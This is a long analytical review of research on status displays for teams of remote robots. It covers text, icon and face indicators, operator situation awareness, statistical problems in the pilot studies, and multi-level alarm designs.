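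Michigan's team used a separate display, the Status Dashboard, with a row for each robot. It showed battery and communications status and warning lights, and a synthetic voice announced faults such as abnormal battery voltages. Olson and colleagues say operators often heard about a fault before they could have noticed it by watching the robot.

One faulty robot can also distort the display of the whole team. Early in the first phase, one of the Michigan robots made such a large error in estimating its own movement that the shared map was badly distorted, and the operators had to pause all the robots while they repaired the map. With a separate map for each robot, the error would probably have affected only one map.

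Kaminka and Elmaliach recommend adding a team drawing to the individual displays instead of replacing them, and both cases support this. The drawing matters most when robots must coordinate closely. They suggest that it could also help when robots have separate jobs, for example with the height of each dot showing how much work that robot has, but they did not test this.

### Designing for awareness or for usability

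Another way to keep track of individual robots is to show each robot's condition on its symbol in the team view. Shankar, Jin and colleagues tried this in *Enhancing RoboFlag Users' Situational Awareness* (2004), using a robot version of capture the flag. The player chose an action for each robot, such as patrolling or chasing an opponent, and the robot carried it out on its own. The original screen listed the robots' status in a panel below the field, where players might not look.

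The researchers made two new versions. The usability version sorted the command buttons into attack, defence and general actions, and hid settings that players rarely needed during a game. The awareness version kept these changes and used each robot's colour to show its fuel level and its shape to show its current type of action. The status panel in this version showed only the robots the player had selected.

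Twenty-four people played with all three versions and rated their awareness with SART:

| Average rating | Original | Usability version | Awareness version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 2.67 | 5.46 | 5.58 |
| Demand on attention | 5.21 | 3.75 | 3.50 |
| Supply of attention | 3.25 | 5.13 | 5.46 |
| Combined SART score | 0.71 | 6.83 | 7.54 |

Both new versions scored far higher than the original (p < .01), but everyone had used the original first, as training, so some of the gain may be due to practice. The comparison between the two new versions is fairer because half of the players started with each. The difference between those two was not statistically significant. Most of it came from the attention ratings, and understanding rose by only 0.12 on a seven-point scale.

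This is weak evidence that designing for awareness brings no extra benefit. Shankar and colleagues accept that their experiment was too small to separate the two effects. They also did not record game scores or test what players knew. If the colours helped players send robots home before the robots' fuel ran out, the results would not show it unless the players also felt more aware.

The two aims overlap. A player who finds the right button sooner has more time to watch the robots, which should improve awareness under Endsley's model. Designing for awareness probably helps most when it reveals something operators need but cannot easily see, as the Bar-Ilan drawing did. In RoboFlag, the fuel levels were already on the screen, and the awareness version only moved them to a better place. It is impossible to tell from these ratings whether colour was a good way to show fuel levels, because the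 researchers changed the colours, the shapes and the status panel all at once.

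## Text, icons and faces as indicators of robot state

A designer can show that a robot's battery is low by writing "weak battery", drawing an empty battery or giving the robot an unhappy face. *How are your robot friends doing?* (Seo, Young and Irani, 2020) compared these approaches. It also examined colour and animation separately, whereas the RoboFlag researchers had changed several things at once. Seo and colleagues published the journal version in 2021.

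The participants acted more as drivers than as supervisors. Each controlled one robot by joystick while trying to keep track of one or two others, which they could follow only through on-screen indicators.

### The driving task and the displays

The participant's robot was a Jackal, a wheeled machine about half a metre long. It was in a different room and had no autonomy. The participant watched its video and drove it between six marked places, around obstacles and under desks. At each place they loaded or unloaded imaginary cargo by pressing a joystick button until a progress bar filled. A second monitor showed a map of the places, but not the robot's position.

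The other robots existed only in software. In the scenario, colleagues were driving them but could not easily talk to the participant, for example because of a language barrier or a poor radio link. Each of these robots appeared over the video as a small 3D model that rolled and turned as the simulated robot moved. An arrow showed its direction of travel and a cone showed where its camera was pointing. The display also gave four of the robot's states, each at one of three levels:

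| State | Best level | Middle level | Worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Strong | Okay | Weak |
| Battery | Strong | Okay | Weak |
| Physical damage | None | Light | Heavy |
| Messages | None | Message | Urgent message |

The researchers left out finer detail because they wanted to remove whatever an operator does not need for general awareness, according to the University of Manitoba's web page for the project, *Visual Team State Indicators*.

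In the text version, each state had a two-word label, such as "weak battery". The researchers tilted the labels by about 45 degrees to fit the same square spaces as the icons.

Each icon corresponded to one label and appeared in the same position. Lines between robots showed connectivity, a full, part-full or empty battery showed charge, and a heart of varying size showed damage. A question mark meant a message, and an exclamation mark meant an urgent one. The lines were hard to tell apart, so the researchers added a tick, a question mark or a cross to them. Both the label and icon versions used green, yellow and red to show the level.

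The face combined all four states into one expression. It was happy when everything was well, and red and angry when the robot's overall condition was bad. All the other faces were yellow, because the researchers thought a green face would look sick. Each expression had three variants, for no message, a message and an urgent message.

The face appeared alongside the icons, so participants could still check the battery icon, but they had to work out the message state from the face. The study therefore compares icons alone with icons plus a face, and it cannot show how well a face would work on its own.

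In the first four pilots, each person used five displays for six and a half minutes each: static text, still icons, moving icons, still icons with a face, and moving icons with a face. Three times per display, without warning, the screen went blank, the robot stopped, and participants answered a questionnaire about the other robots' current states. This was a freeze probe, though the questions covered only what the indicators showed. At the end, participants said which display they preferred and why.

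### What each pilot changed

| Pilot | People | Other robots | Main change | Preferred text | Preferred icons or faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | First test | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | A second robot to track | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Grey instead of colour | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | Unclear | Answer options matched the display | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | Fewer questions at a time | Not reported | Not reported |

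In the first pilot, people who preferred text said it was precise. One explained, "I don't need to think". People who preferred icons said a picture was easier to take in while driving, and one complained of having to decipher both the words and their colours. Recall barely differed between the displays. The researchers suspected that tracking one robot was too easy to reveal a difference, so they added a second robot.

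The five people in the second pilot struggled to remember both robots' states, and one said there were "too many things to look out for at the same time". The choice of display still made little difference to recall. The person who preferred text said it was easy to remember while answering the questionnaire, where all the answer options were in words. Anyone who had been looking at icons had to translate them first.

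The researchers dealt with colour before returning to that problem. In the third pilot, five people used grey versions of all the displays, with one other robot to track. Their comments resembled those from the first pilot, and the researchers dropped the grey displays.

For the fourth pilot, Seo and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire so that people who had seen icons answered by choosing icons. Half of the ten participants preferred text, a larger share than in any earlier pilot, so text had probably not been popular only because it matched the old questionnaire. It is unclear exactly what the participants saw. Seo and colleagues write that the procedure was the same as in the third pilot, which had grey displays and one other robot, but participants' comments mention two robots and a green circle.

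The fifth pilot tested whether people would do better with fewer questions. The new questionnaire asked for one state of one robot, and then whether that robot's states were good or bad in general. It appeared eight times in ten minutes with each display. The researchers also dropped the moving versions of the displays. People did worse with the shorter questionnaire.

Comparisons between the pilot studies are weak because each had different participants, and some had only five. Collisions during the first study also badly damaged the robot's camera, so all later participants drove with a different one. If performance had dropped in the second study, either the new camera or the extra robot could have caused it.

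### Words against pictures

Across the four pilot studies with reported preferences, 22 of the 35 participants preferred icons or faces and 13 preferred text. Seo and colleagues call text "a viable candidate" and recommend considering icons where perceived workload matters.

The count probably overstates how popular pictures were. Only one of the five displays used text, so people choosing a favourite at random would have picked pictures about 28 times out of 35. The tilt also put text at a disadvantage, since most people read sloping words more slowly than level ones. A fairer comparison would offer level text and one set of still icons.

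Seo and colleagues had expected people to understand the text but prefer icons, partly because of research on road signs. *Visibility distance of highway signs among young, middle-aged, and older observers* (Ghali, Brown and colleagues, 1990) compared text and icon versions of four signs, by day and at dusk. People could make out the icons from much further away, which would give drivers almost twice as long to respond. Seo and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment with signs that moved sideways across the viewer's field of vision. People could identify icons at smaller sizes than text in nearly all cases, and the advantage grew when the signs moved faster.

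These experiments mostly measured whether people could make out a sign. Letters blur with distance before a bold shape does, but the Manitoba participants sat about 65 centimetres from a large, sharp monitor and could read any label they looked at directly. The road-sign experiments are a better guide to peripheral vision, which is also blurred. An operator watching the video might notice an empty battery icon in peripheral vision without being able to read "weak battery". Seo and colleagues did not track participants' eyes, so they cannot say how often people relied on such glimpses.

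A visible icon may also be hard to understand, whereas anyone who reads English can understand the words "Weak battery" without having to learn what they mean. Ghali and colleagues found that people understood some of their icons much better than others, and the US Federal Highway Administration reports that older drivers understood symbol signs less well than younger drivers. In Endsley's terms, an icon can improve perception without improving comprehension.

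Some newer screens still use text. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), each robot's video shows its name, remaining battery percentage and number of collisions.

### Do short labels turn into icons?

Text did better than Seo and colleagues expected. They guess that people who have seen a short coloured label many times may stop reading it and recognise it as a single shape, as they would an icon. The researchers call this *iconification* and leave it for future work.

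Their own data cannot confirm or refute this guess about how quickly people take in a label, because the questionnaires measured what people remembered after the screen went blank. After training, each person also used the text display for only six and a half minutes, or ten in the fifth pilot, which is not long to form a new habit.

A direct test would flash a label for a fraction of a second and time how long people take to report the state, both at the start and after several hours of practice. If people come to recognise labels by their look, as they do icons, text should be slower than icons at first and then catch up. Researchers could then replace "weak battery" with "poor battery", keeping the colour and position the same. This should slow people who had learned the look of the old label but have little effect on those who read the words.

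Such a test would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that participants relied only on colour and position. Each label had the same colour and position as the matching icon, so someone who knew where the battery indicator was could see that it was green and ignore everything else about it. One participant in the fourth pilot preferred "the color not the texture itself", which fits this account. In that case, the labels would not have become icons, because participants would have been using both as coloured dots. Showing practised users plain coloured dots in the same positions would reveal how much the words and pictures had added.

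### Soldiers choosing between text and images

The format people say they prefer may differ from the one they use when they are busy. In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018) recorded which format soldiers requested. In February 2016, 29 soldiers from the officer candidate school at Fort Benning took part in a simulated patrol. The software moved them along a city street while they clicked on enemy soldiers and armed civilians. A simulated robot, which they did not control, patrolled other streets.

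The soldiers could request a report from the robot at any time, but it had new information only every ten seconds. An image report was a picture from the robot's camera with boxes around the threats. A text report gave the number of threats, critical threats (people with rocket launchers) and harmless people in the same scene. The soldiers needed these reports to judge whether the robot was safe. Its surroundings were unsafe if they contained three threats or one critical threat.

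Seventeen soldiers requested mostly text and 12 requested mostly images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, 22 of the soldiers (reported as 75%) favoured the same format on at least six of the eight routes, whether few or many people appeared on their own street.

Barber and colleagues tested this result against an even split between consistent and inconsistent soldiers. That comparison understates the result, because only about 29% of soldiers would have been so consistent if each had chosen a format at random, with equal odds, on every route. Even so, 25 of the 29 soldiers used both formats at some point. The researchers suggest letting soldiers tell a robot which format they prefer before a mission, while keeping the other available.

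The study provides little evidence on how text compares with icons, because its images were camera pictures and its text gave totals that people using the pictures had to count themselves. Some soldiers told the researchers that they chose text because it gave the totals, so they might have preferred an image report with the totals printed underneath. Others found the text hard to scan because all three numbers had the same font, size and colour. The coloured labels used in Manitoba would have reduced this problem.

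It is also unclear whether either format gave soldiers better awareness of the robot. The format they preferred did not reliably correlate with their scores on awareness questions, but the published correlations cover only questions about the soldier's own street.

### Why most people disliked the faces

Of the ten people in the first pilot who preferred icons or faces to text, seven disliked the faces, mainly because they found them confusing. One said that the face was unclear and "very big". The three who liked the faces mostly valued being able to see a robot's overall situation. In the third pilot, a participant complained that the face hid the robot's movement.

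In 1973, the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed representing data as faces in which each feature stood for a different variable, such as eyebrow slant for one and nose size for another. *Distinct 3D Glyphs with Data Layering for Highly Dense Multivariate Data Plots* (2016) reports that tests found these faces inefficient to read, and that people have trouble detecting small differences in such complex symbols. People also react emotionally to faces, and *Visualization of a multidimensional point cloud as a 3D swarm of avatars* (2025) warns that an expression may look friendly or untrustworthy regardless of the data behind it.

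The Manitoba face used a few broad expressions, so people did not have to judge small differences in the eyebrows. But merging the robot's states into one expression lost information. An angry face could mean a failing battery, heavy damage or several problems together, and the operator would have to look at the icons to find out which. Seo and colleagues do not explain how the software chose an expression for a robot with mixed states, such as a strong battery and a weak connection. They acknowledge that hiding the message state in the face may have made that state harder to recall.

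The face had little chance to help participants answer the questionnaires. In the first four pilots, they had to report every state separately, which they could not do from a face that summarized the states. Only the fifth pilot asked whether a robot's condition was good or bad in general, and Seo and colleagues do not report the answers to that question separately. A face might work better as a filter for someone with many robots, who could look for angry faces and then check those robots' icons, but the pilots did not test this.

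Designers still give robots human expressions. *ARTOO-DARTU* (Fronk, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset display for people working beside a warehouse robot that drives itself where they send it. Icons show its battery, heat, network connection and need for maintenance, while a cartoon thought bubble carries messages in the first person. When the battery drops from 100% to 75%, the bubble reads "I'm a little tired!" This message has the same weakness as the face, because only the icon identifies the battery. Fronk and colleagues did not test the icons and messages separately.

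*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) recommends simple signals, such as coloured lights, for a robot's status, and reserving speech and gestures for its intentions, such as an upcoming turn. The evidence comes from people watching one robot in videos or in a museum, so it applies only loosely to someone who supervises a team from a screen.

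### Animation and colour

Seven of the ten people in the first pilot preferred still indicators to moving ones. One said the animation made the screen "too busy" and stressed them. Another liked the animation because they could see a robot's state "in the corner of your eyes" while working on the main task.

Ratings from the fourth pilot partly support the complaints. On a scale from 0 to 20, people rated their effort at 15.05 with moving indicators and 13.75 with still ones (p < .05). However, the researchers tested many ratings, so one or two differences of this size could appear by chance. Animation lowered ratings of time pressure from 12.0 to 10.0 when there were only icons, but raised them from 9.7 to 11.6 when there was a face.

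The researchers chose an extreme form of animation, in which the indicators moved continuously, in a loop of about 1.3 seconds, and did nothing special when a state changed. Movement attracts attention, so the indicators attracted it all the time, even when nothing had changed. In the search example, the supervisor needs to notice when robot 3's signal drops from strong to weak. An icon that moved only then would be less distracting and more informative. Seo and colleagues suggest this but did not try it.

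They also recommend colour to show the level of a state. Participants praised it, and using the same red for every serious problem makes sense. But the recommendation is based on comments, because nobody in the third pilot saw both the colour and grey versions. Five people who had used only grey indicators could not say whether they would have done better with colour.

Colour alone would also be unreliable for some operators. Two of the 22 men in the Army study had a red-green colour deficiency. They might confuse a red indicator with a green one, but could still read the words "weak battery" or recognise an icon of an empty battery.

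Colours can also mean different things in different systems. *The Ballad of the Bots* (2024) describes a robot-team interface that outlines a robot in red when it is in danger and in green when the operator is setting its route. Someone used to the Manitoba display might think the green outline meant the robot was healthy. The interface also turns hazard readings into sound, which leaves the operator's eyes free. A participant in the third Manitoba pilot asked for sound alerts, but Seo and colleagues did not add any.

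### Watching robots without having to act

Participants in the Manitoba task could not act on what the indicators showed, and they lost nothing by ignoring them. When a robot's battery was weak, for example, they could not send it home or take over its work. Seo and colleagues accept that this may have reduced people's motivation to keep track of the robots' states.

The participants' preferences are also limited as evidence, because people could judge whether a display was pleasant and helped them answer questions, but never found out whether it helped them save a robot. Someone who had lost a robot after failing to notice a change in a still icon might have been more tolerant of animation.

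Supervising also differs from driving. *Attune* (2026) describes remote operators of delivery and search robots who watch camera feeds for long periods or wait for alerts, and may rarely need to step in. They have more time to read a label than someone steering a robot under a desk. But with ten robots, the Manitoba display would show 40 state indicators, and that many two-word labels might be too much text to scan. Seo and colleagues tested at most two robots and eight indicators, and one participant already found that too many, saying "I could remember only one of them."

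## What operators recalled and how well they thought they had done

In the Manitoba pilots, people remembered about as much about the other robots whether the display used words, icons or faces. But in the first pilot, their opinion of their own performance varied with the display. Seo and colleagues conclude that the look of a display may change how well people think they did without changing what they know. This would be a problem for anyone who chooses a display by asking operators which one works best. However, the evidence is weak, and it is unclear which display made people feel they had done better.

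### Recall and ratings in the first pilot

For each display, the 15 people each answered three questionnaires about one robot's four states, giving 12 scored answers per person. They got 63.45% right on average, with no reliable difference between the displays.

After using each display, operators also rated their performance from 0 to 20 on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. These ratings did differ between displays (F(4,56) = 2.99, p ≈ .03). Chance alone would produce an F of about 1.

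| Display | Average performance rating |
|---|---|
| Icons without a face (still and moving) | 5.00 |
| Text | 5.53 |
| Moving icons with a face | 6.27 |
| Still icons with a face | 7.87 |

Seo and colleagues do not report the average for moving icons with a face, but readers can calculate it from the averages for still icons with a face (7.87) and for both face displays together (7.07).

Only still icons with a face differed significantly from text, by 2.34 points (F(1,14) = 4.78, p ≈ .046). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 4.64 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly a quarter of the scale. The result would also not be significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons made with text.

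### Did people feel better or worse with a face?

In their 2020 preprint, Seo and colleagues contradict themselves about how well people thought they had done. They say that 0 is the positive end of every scale and 20 the negative end, and that a lower NASA-TLX score means "less task load and better performance". By that rule, people thought they did worse with the face (7.87) than with text (5.53). But Seo and colleagues write that people thought they did better with the face, and they say the same when they compare both face displays with icons alone. The abstract of the 2021 journal version does not mention these ratings, so it does not resolve the contradiction.

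The researchers may have described the scale correctly and then misread their results, which is easy to do with the NASA-TLX performance item because low scores on it are good. A misreading would also fit the complaints that the faces were confusing. It would fit the ratings too, since averages between 5 and 8 would then mean that people were fairly satisfied, which is believable for a task that the researchers thought was too easy.

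Alternatively, 20 may have been the best score for the performance item in the researchers' software, and they may have forgotten to mention this exception. In that case, people felt most successful with the faces and least successful with icons alone. But the average of 5 out of 20 for icons alone would then mean that people thought they had done very badly with the format that many of them said was easiest to use.

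More likely, lower scores were better and the face made people feel less successful. The direction matters in practice because a supervisor who feels well informed but isn't has no reason to check robot 3's signal, while one who knows more than they think may waste time rechecking it but is less likely to lose the robot.

### Did belief change without awareness?

Whichever way the scale ran, the claim that belief changed but awareness did not needs evidence for both parts. The only evidence that awareness stayed the same is that the researchers found no difference in recall, and the first pilot could easily have missed one.

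With 12 answers per person per display, luck has a large effect on each score. Someone who would get 63% right in the long run could easily get six right with one display and nine with another. Averaging over 15 people reduces this noise, but the difference between two displays would still have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points, not counting the added variation if a display suits some people better than others, as it may. Ratings for text and the face differed by 2.34 points out of 20, or 12% of the scale. The researchers could have missed a change in recall that was nearly as large relative to its own scale.

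The evidence that belief changed is also weak. The questionnaire after each display had the six NASA-TLX items and at least five more ratings, covering nausea, the speed of the task, and whether the display demanded attention, distracted people or helped them stay aware. If none of these 11 ratings really differed between displays, and they were independent of each other, the chance that at least one would reach p < .05 anyway is

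1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%.

The researchers ran a second analysis on the four picture displays to separate the effects of faces and animation. This additional analysis gave them more chances to find an effect.

A real effect should appear again in new participants. In the fourth pilot, with ten people, perceived performance did not differ reliably between displays. Ratings of effort and time pressure did differ, but neither had differed in the first pilot. Ten people are too few to rule out an effect on perceived performance, but chance would often produce this kind of pattern, in which different scales reach significance each time.

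It is also unclear what people were rating, because they were driving and loading cargo as well as keeping track of the other robots. Someone who had just hit a desk might give a poor rating regardless of what they knew about the other robot's battery. The rating of how much the display helped people stay aware was more relevant, and it did not differ reliably between displays. People's ratings of their confidence in their answers about the robots would have been more relevant still, but Seo and colleagues collected these ratings without reporting them.

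The researchers write that people's opinion of their own awareness "does not correlate" with their actual performance. They report no correlation coefficient, so this seems to mean only that ratings differed between displays while recall did not. That doesn't show that individuals misjudged their own awareness. Suppose half the participants remember more with icons, the other half remember more with text, and everyone gives a higher rating to the display they remembered more with. Average recall could be the same for both displays even though every participant judged their own awareness correctly. Testing the claim would require comparing each person's ratings with their own recall.

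Seo and colleagues may still be right. People could plausibly judge their awareness by how easy a display feels to use, which need not match how much they remember from it. The pilot studies are a good reason to test the idea, and the University of Manitoba calls the resulting guidelines "initial".

In the indicator pilots, icons and faces did not reliably improve recall over text, which is a poor basis for claiming that the new indicators improve awareness. Seo (2021) writes in the abstract of *Novel egocentric robot teleoperation interfaces for search and rescue*, a doctoral thesis that draws on this work, that the designs help operators increase their situation awareness and overall performance. That may be true of other interfaces in the thesis, such as one that combines two cameras.

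### How much people actually knew

The raw recall scores overstate how much people knew. Each question had three possible answers, so someone who had never looked at the indicators would still get about a third right by guessing.

A simple correction assumes that people know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing correctly. The share they get right is then

p = k + (1 − k)c,

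which rearranges to

k = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Suppose an operator knows two of robot 3's four states and guesses the other two, with a 1/3 chance of getting each right. On average they will get 2.67 of the four right, or 67%. With c = 1/3, the formula corrects this to 50%, the share they knew.

In the first pilot, the average score of 63.45% becomes about 45%, which is fewer than two of the robot's four states. That leaves plenty of room for a better display to help, so the small number of answers is a more likely reason for finding no difference between displays than the one Seo and colleagues suspected. They thought the pilot was too easy, partly because one person answered everything correctly.

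After the fifth pilot, the researchers compared recall across the three question formats they had used. The corrected scores are much lower:

| Question format | Answers correct | After correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| All states, with answer options in words | 53.61% | 30% |
| All states, with options that matched the display | 41.67% | 12.5% |
| One state at a time | 20.83% | −19% |

The correction is rough. Someone who remembers that a battery was not strong, but not whether it was okay or weak, has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly. The formula counts some of that partial knowledge as full knowledge. The last row's estimate of −19% is impossible, since the share of answers known can't be negative, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must be wrong there.

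These scores also limit what the later pilots can show about displays, because a good display and a bad one would produce similar scores if people could barely do better than guessing. The first pilot, despite its size, is therefore the study's best evidence on whether the display affected recall.

### Who was in the comparison of question formats?

Seo and colleagues say that 25 people answered with word options, 10 with matching options and 6 with the short questionnaire. The 25 would be everyone from the first three pilots, which would make the comparison very hard to interpret, because 20 of them had only one other robot to track, while the people with the short questionnaire had two. Five of the 25 saw only grey displays.

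But the reported result, F(2,18) = 14.37, cannot come from 41 people. In a comparison of separate groups, the second number in brackets is the number of people minus the number of groups, so 41 people in three groups would give 38. A value of 18 means 21 people, which would be the total if the word-options group had 5 people instead of 25.

The other published figures confirm this. The standard errors of the three averages are 4.66, 3.29 and 4.25. If the researchers used one shared estimate of how much people varied, multiplying each standard error by the square root of its group's size should give the same number. With groups of 5, 10 and 6, the result is 10.4 in all three cases. Calculating F from the three averages and these group sizes gives 14.37, the reported value.

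The five people were probably those in the second pilot, who tracked two robots in colour. On the three still displays, which the fifth pilot also used, they would have answered 360 questions in total (5 people × 2 robots × 4 states × 3 questionnaires × 3 displays), and 193 correct answers out of 360 is 53.61%. The third pilot also had five people, but they tracked one robot, and no whole number of correct answers would give them 53.61%.

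This makes the comparison fairer than it first appears, because the word-option and short-question groups had the same number of robots and probably both saw colour. The comparison is also much smaller, and each format still had different people. One person with a very good memory would noticeably raise the average of a group of five.

The difference between word options and matching options is not quite statistically significant on its own (p ≈ .051, calculated from the published averages and standard errors). Most of the overall result comes from the short questionnaire.

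If the matching options did make the task harder, the reason might be that the pictures in the questionnaire were grey. Someone who remembered only that the connection indicator was green could easily translate that into "strong" when choosing from a list of words, but with the pictures they would instead have to work out which grey drawing matched the green indicator.

The results for the text display make the new format less convincing as a full explanation. People who had been looking at text still chose from words in the fourth pilot, so the new format should have made little difference to them, but their recall was not reliably better than guessing (p ≈ .21). The group may have been less attentive, or the task may have been harder, since comments from that pilot suggest that at least some people had two robots to track.

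The second pilot also hints at how adding a robot affects recall. After correction, its five participants knew about 2.4 of the eight states, compared with 1.8 of four in the first pilot. They may have remembered slightly more in total, but a much smaller share of what was displayed. If people can hold only two or three such facts in mind while driving, a supervisor with 40 indicators would have to check them rather than remember them, and recall accuracy would be a poor test of the display.

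### Why the short questions gave scores below chance

Asking about one randomly chosen state should give about the same percentage as asking about all of them. Someone who knows three of eight states can answer three-eighths of the questions either way. The short questionnaire interrupted people about every 75 seconds, compared with every 130 seconds before, which may have made it harder to keep up with the robots. But even people who had forgotten everything should have scored about 33% by guessing, and the operators scored 20.83%.

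A score of 20.83% is unlikely to be bad luck. Six people answered eight short questionnaires with each of three displays, or 144 questionnaires in total. If each had one scored question, 20.83% is 30 correct answers. Guessing would give about 48, a third of the total, and would produce a score as low as 30 only about once in a thousand times. Seo and colleagues found scores reliably below a third with the text display and with the face display.

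They suggest several reasons for people's difficulty, including the number of states and the style of the pictures. These could explain why people forgot the answers, but people who forgot and guessed would still get a third right on average. For scores to fall below that, people must have tended to choose wrong answers, or the scores must mean something else.

The scoring may well be the cause. The short questionnaire had two parts, one about a single state and one an overall good-or-bad judgement, and Seo and colleagues do not explain how they combined the two answers.

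If an answer counted only when both parts were right, the chance of guessing correctly was 1/3 × 1/2, or 17%. A score of 20.83% would then be slightly above chance, and the correction would give 5% instead of −19%. This would explain the apparently below-chance score, though people would still have known very little.

The researchers may instead have counted only correct reports of the state but divided by the total number of questions, including the good-or-bad ones. That would have halved everyone's score. The true figure would then be 41.67%, exactly the average for the matching options in the fourth pilot. This may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the short questions did not reduce recall compared with that pilot.

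If the score was a simple average of the two parts, guessing would give about 42%, and the result would be even harder to explain.

People might also really have chosen wrong answers more often than they would have by guessing, for example because they remembered old information. If a robot's battery had just dropped from strong to okay, someone who had last checked it a minute earlier would confidently answer "strong", while someone who knew nothing would have a one-in-three chance of being right. This would be a real failure of awareness, worse than ignorance, and it could have happened often if the states tended to change shortly before the questions.

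The choice of questions may also have lowered the scores by chance. The researchers fixed the order of the simulated robots and the times of the questionnaires, so the six people probably faced many of the same correct answers. If people tend to guess "okay" when unsure, and "okay" was rarely correct, all six would score badly for the same reason. With only eight questions per display, a few such guesses would noticeably lower a score.

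Seo and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the individual answers. Until then, their finding that asking about fewer states "reduces the accuracy dramatically" is not safe to rely on.

### An experiment to settle the question

A better experiment would compare just two displays, such as text and still icons with a face, and use the same colours and positions in both. Each person would supervise four simulated self-driving robots for about 20 minutes with each display, and half the participants would start with each display. They would have to act on what they saw, for example by sending a robot home before its battery ran out, so that they had a reason to pay attention.

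The task would stop 12 times per display at unpredictable moments. Each time, participants would answer one question about each robot, giving 48 answers per display instead of 12. The software would choose the states at random and make each level the correct answer equally often, so that habitually guessing "okay" would neither help nor hurt. It would also record when each state last changed, to show whether participants were giving outdated answers. A random half of the participants would choose their answers from words and the other half from coloured pictures, whichever display they were using.

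After using each display, people would estimate how many of the 48 questions they had answered correctly. This is better than the NASA-TLX item because it covers only awareness and uses the same units as recall. Someone who guesses 36 when the true score is 28 has overestimated by 8. Nobody can misread the direction of the scale, and the researchers could check whether each person's estimates rise and fall with their recall.

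Before starting, the researchers would state the largest difference in recall they would treat as unimportant, say 5 percentage points. To conclude that awareness had not changed, they would have to show that the difference was smaller than this, not just fail to find one. That would take roughly 90 people, assuming the displays really are equal and the advantage of one over the other varies between people by about 10 points.

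If the estimates then differed between the displays while recall stayed within 5 points, Seo and colleagues would be right that a display can change how aware people think they are without changing how aware they are. If recall and the estimates rose and fell together, people would have been judging their awareness sensibly. A few live probes, with the indicators still visible, would show whether people can quickly check a display they remember poorly.

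## The number of levels on a state indicator

The Manitoba indicators showed every state at three levels, such as strong, okay and weak. Seo and colleagues suggest that two levels, okay and not okay, would burden operators less than three or five, but they left the comparison for later work. Nobody appears to have published that comparison since, for these indicators or any other display of a robot team. The closest evidence comes from studies of alarms in simulated factories and cockpits that varied the number of levels.

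### How much there is to know

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An indicator with *L* equally likely levels carries log₂ *L* bits, so four such independent indicators carry 4 log₂ *L* bits.

| Levels per state | Possible combinations for one robot | Bits for one robot | Bits for two robots | Chance of guessing one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
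| 2 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 81 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 33% |
| 5 | 625 | 9.3 | 18.6 | 20% |

These figures are upper limits, because the levels are not usually equally likely. Suppose a battery is strong 90% of the time, okay 7% and weak 3%. A three-level indicator then carries an average of 0.56 bits instead of 1.58, and merging okay with weak only reduces this to 0.47. The third level adds very little to remember while the team is healthy, but it adds more when several robots are in trouble and the supervisor has the least attention to spare.

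Extra levels also make the display change more often. As a battery runs down from full to empty, a two-level indicator changes once and a five-level indicator changes four times. If the reading is noisy, as signal strength usually is, each boundary between levels is another place where the indicator can flicker.

### Why raw recall scores are not comparable

The last column of the table shows a problem with using a memory questionnaire to test Seo and colleagues' suggestion: guesses are right more often when there are fewer levels. An operator who knows 45% of the states, about the average in the first Manitoba pilot after correcting for guessing, and guesses the rest would score 72.5% with two levels, 63.3% with three and 56% with five. A researcher who compared the raw scores would conclude that two levels improved awareness, although the operator knew the same share of the states each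 time.

Correcting for guessing removes this bias, but partial knowledge still distorts the comparison. An operator who remembers only that robot 3's battery was not strong would score 100% on a two-level question but would average 25% on a three-level one after correction.

In a fair test, every group would answer a question that does not depend on the indicator's levels, such as whether robot 3 can finish its route without recharging. Counting how many robots each group brought back would be even better.

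### Alarms that grade their certainty

An ordinary alarm has two levels, silent and sounding. Designers usually set it to sound on slight evidence so that it misses few real faults, but then it often sounds when nothing is wrong. People start to respond slowly or not at all, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which uses extra levels to show how probable a fault is. They tested a four-level version on people who did a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers. The extra levels improved monitoring when tracking was difficult, but only four people took part.

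The levels on a likelihood alarm show how certain a fault is, while those on a battery indicator show how serious a condition is, so results from one may not apply to the other. But in both cases the operator has to decide whether to act based on an indicator with several levels.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, randomly assigned 44 students to alarms with two, three or four levels. The students ran a simulated chemical plant. They earned points for ordering chemicals, which meant subtracting three-digit numbers, and lost points for wrong decisions about containers of the finished product. Software checked each container, and the student had five seconds to decide whether to repair it, based only on the software's output.

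Thirty of the 100 containers were faulty. All three alarms gave a green light to the same number of containers and an alert for the other 68, of which about 29 were faulty. They differed only in how they divided up the alerts:

| Alarm | Alert | Chance of a fault | Number of alerts | Average number repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
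| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two (p < .0001), and fewer still with four (p < .01). The reduction came mostly from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they let through and their performance at ordering chemicals did not differ reliably with the number of levels.

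### When can another level help?

Needless repairs and missed faults both carried a two-point penalty, so the best policy was to repair a container only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. With two levels, that would have meant ignoring every alert and making 29 mistakes. With three levels, it would have meant repairing on red and ignoring yellow, which would have reduced the mistakes to 17 (2 needless repairs and 15 missed faults).

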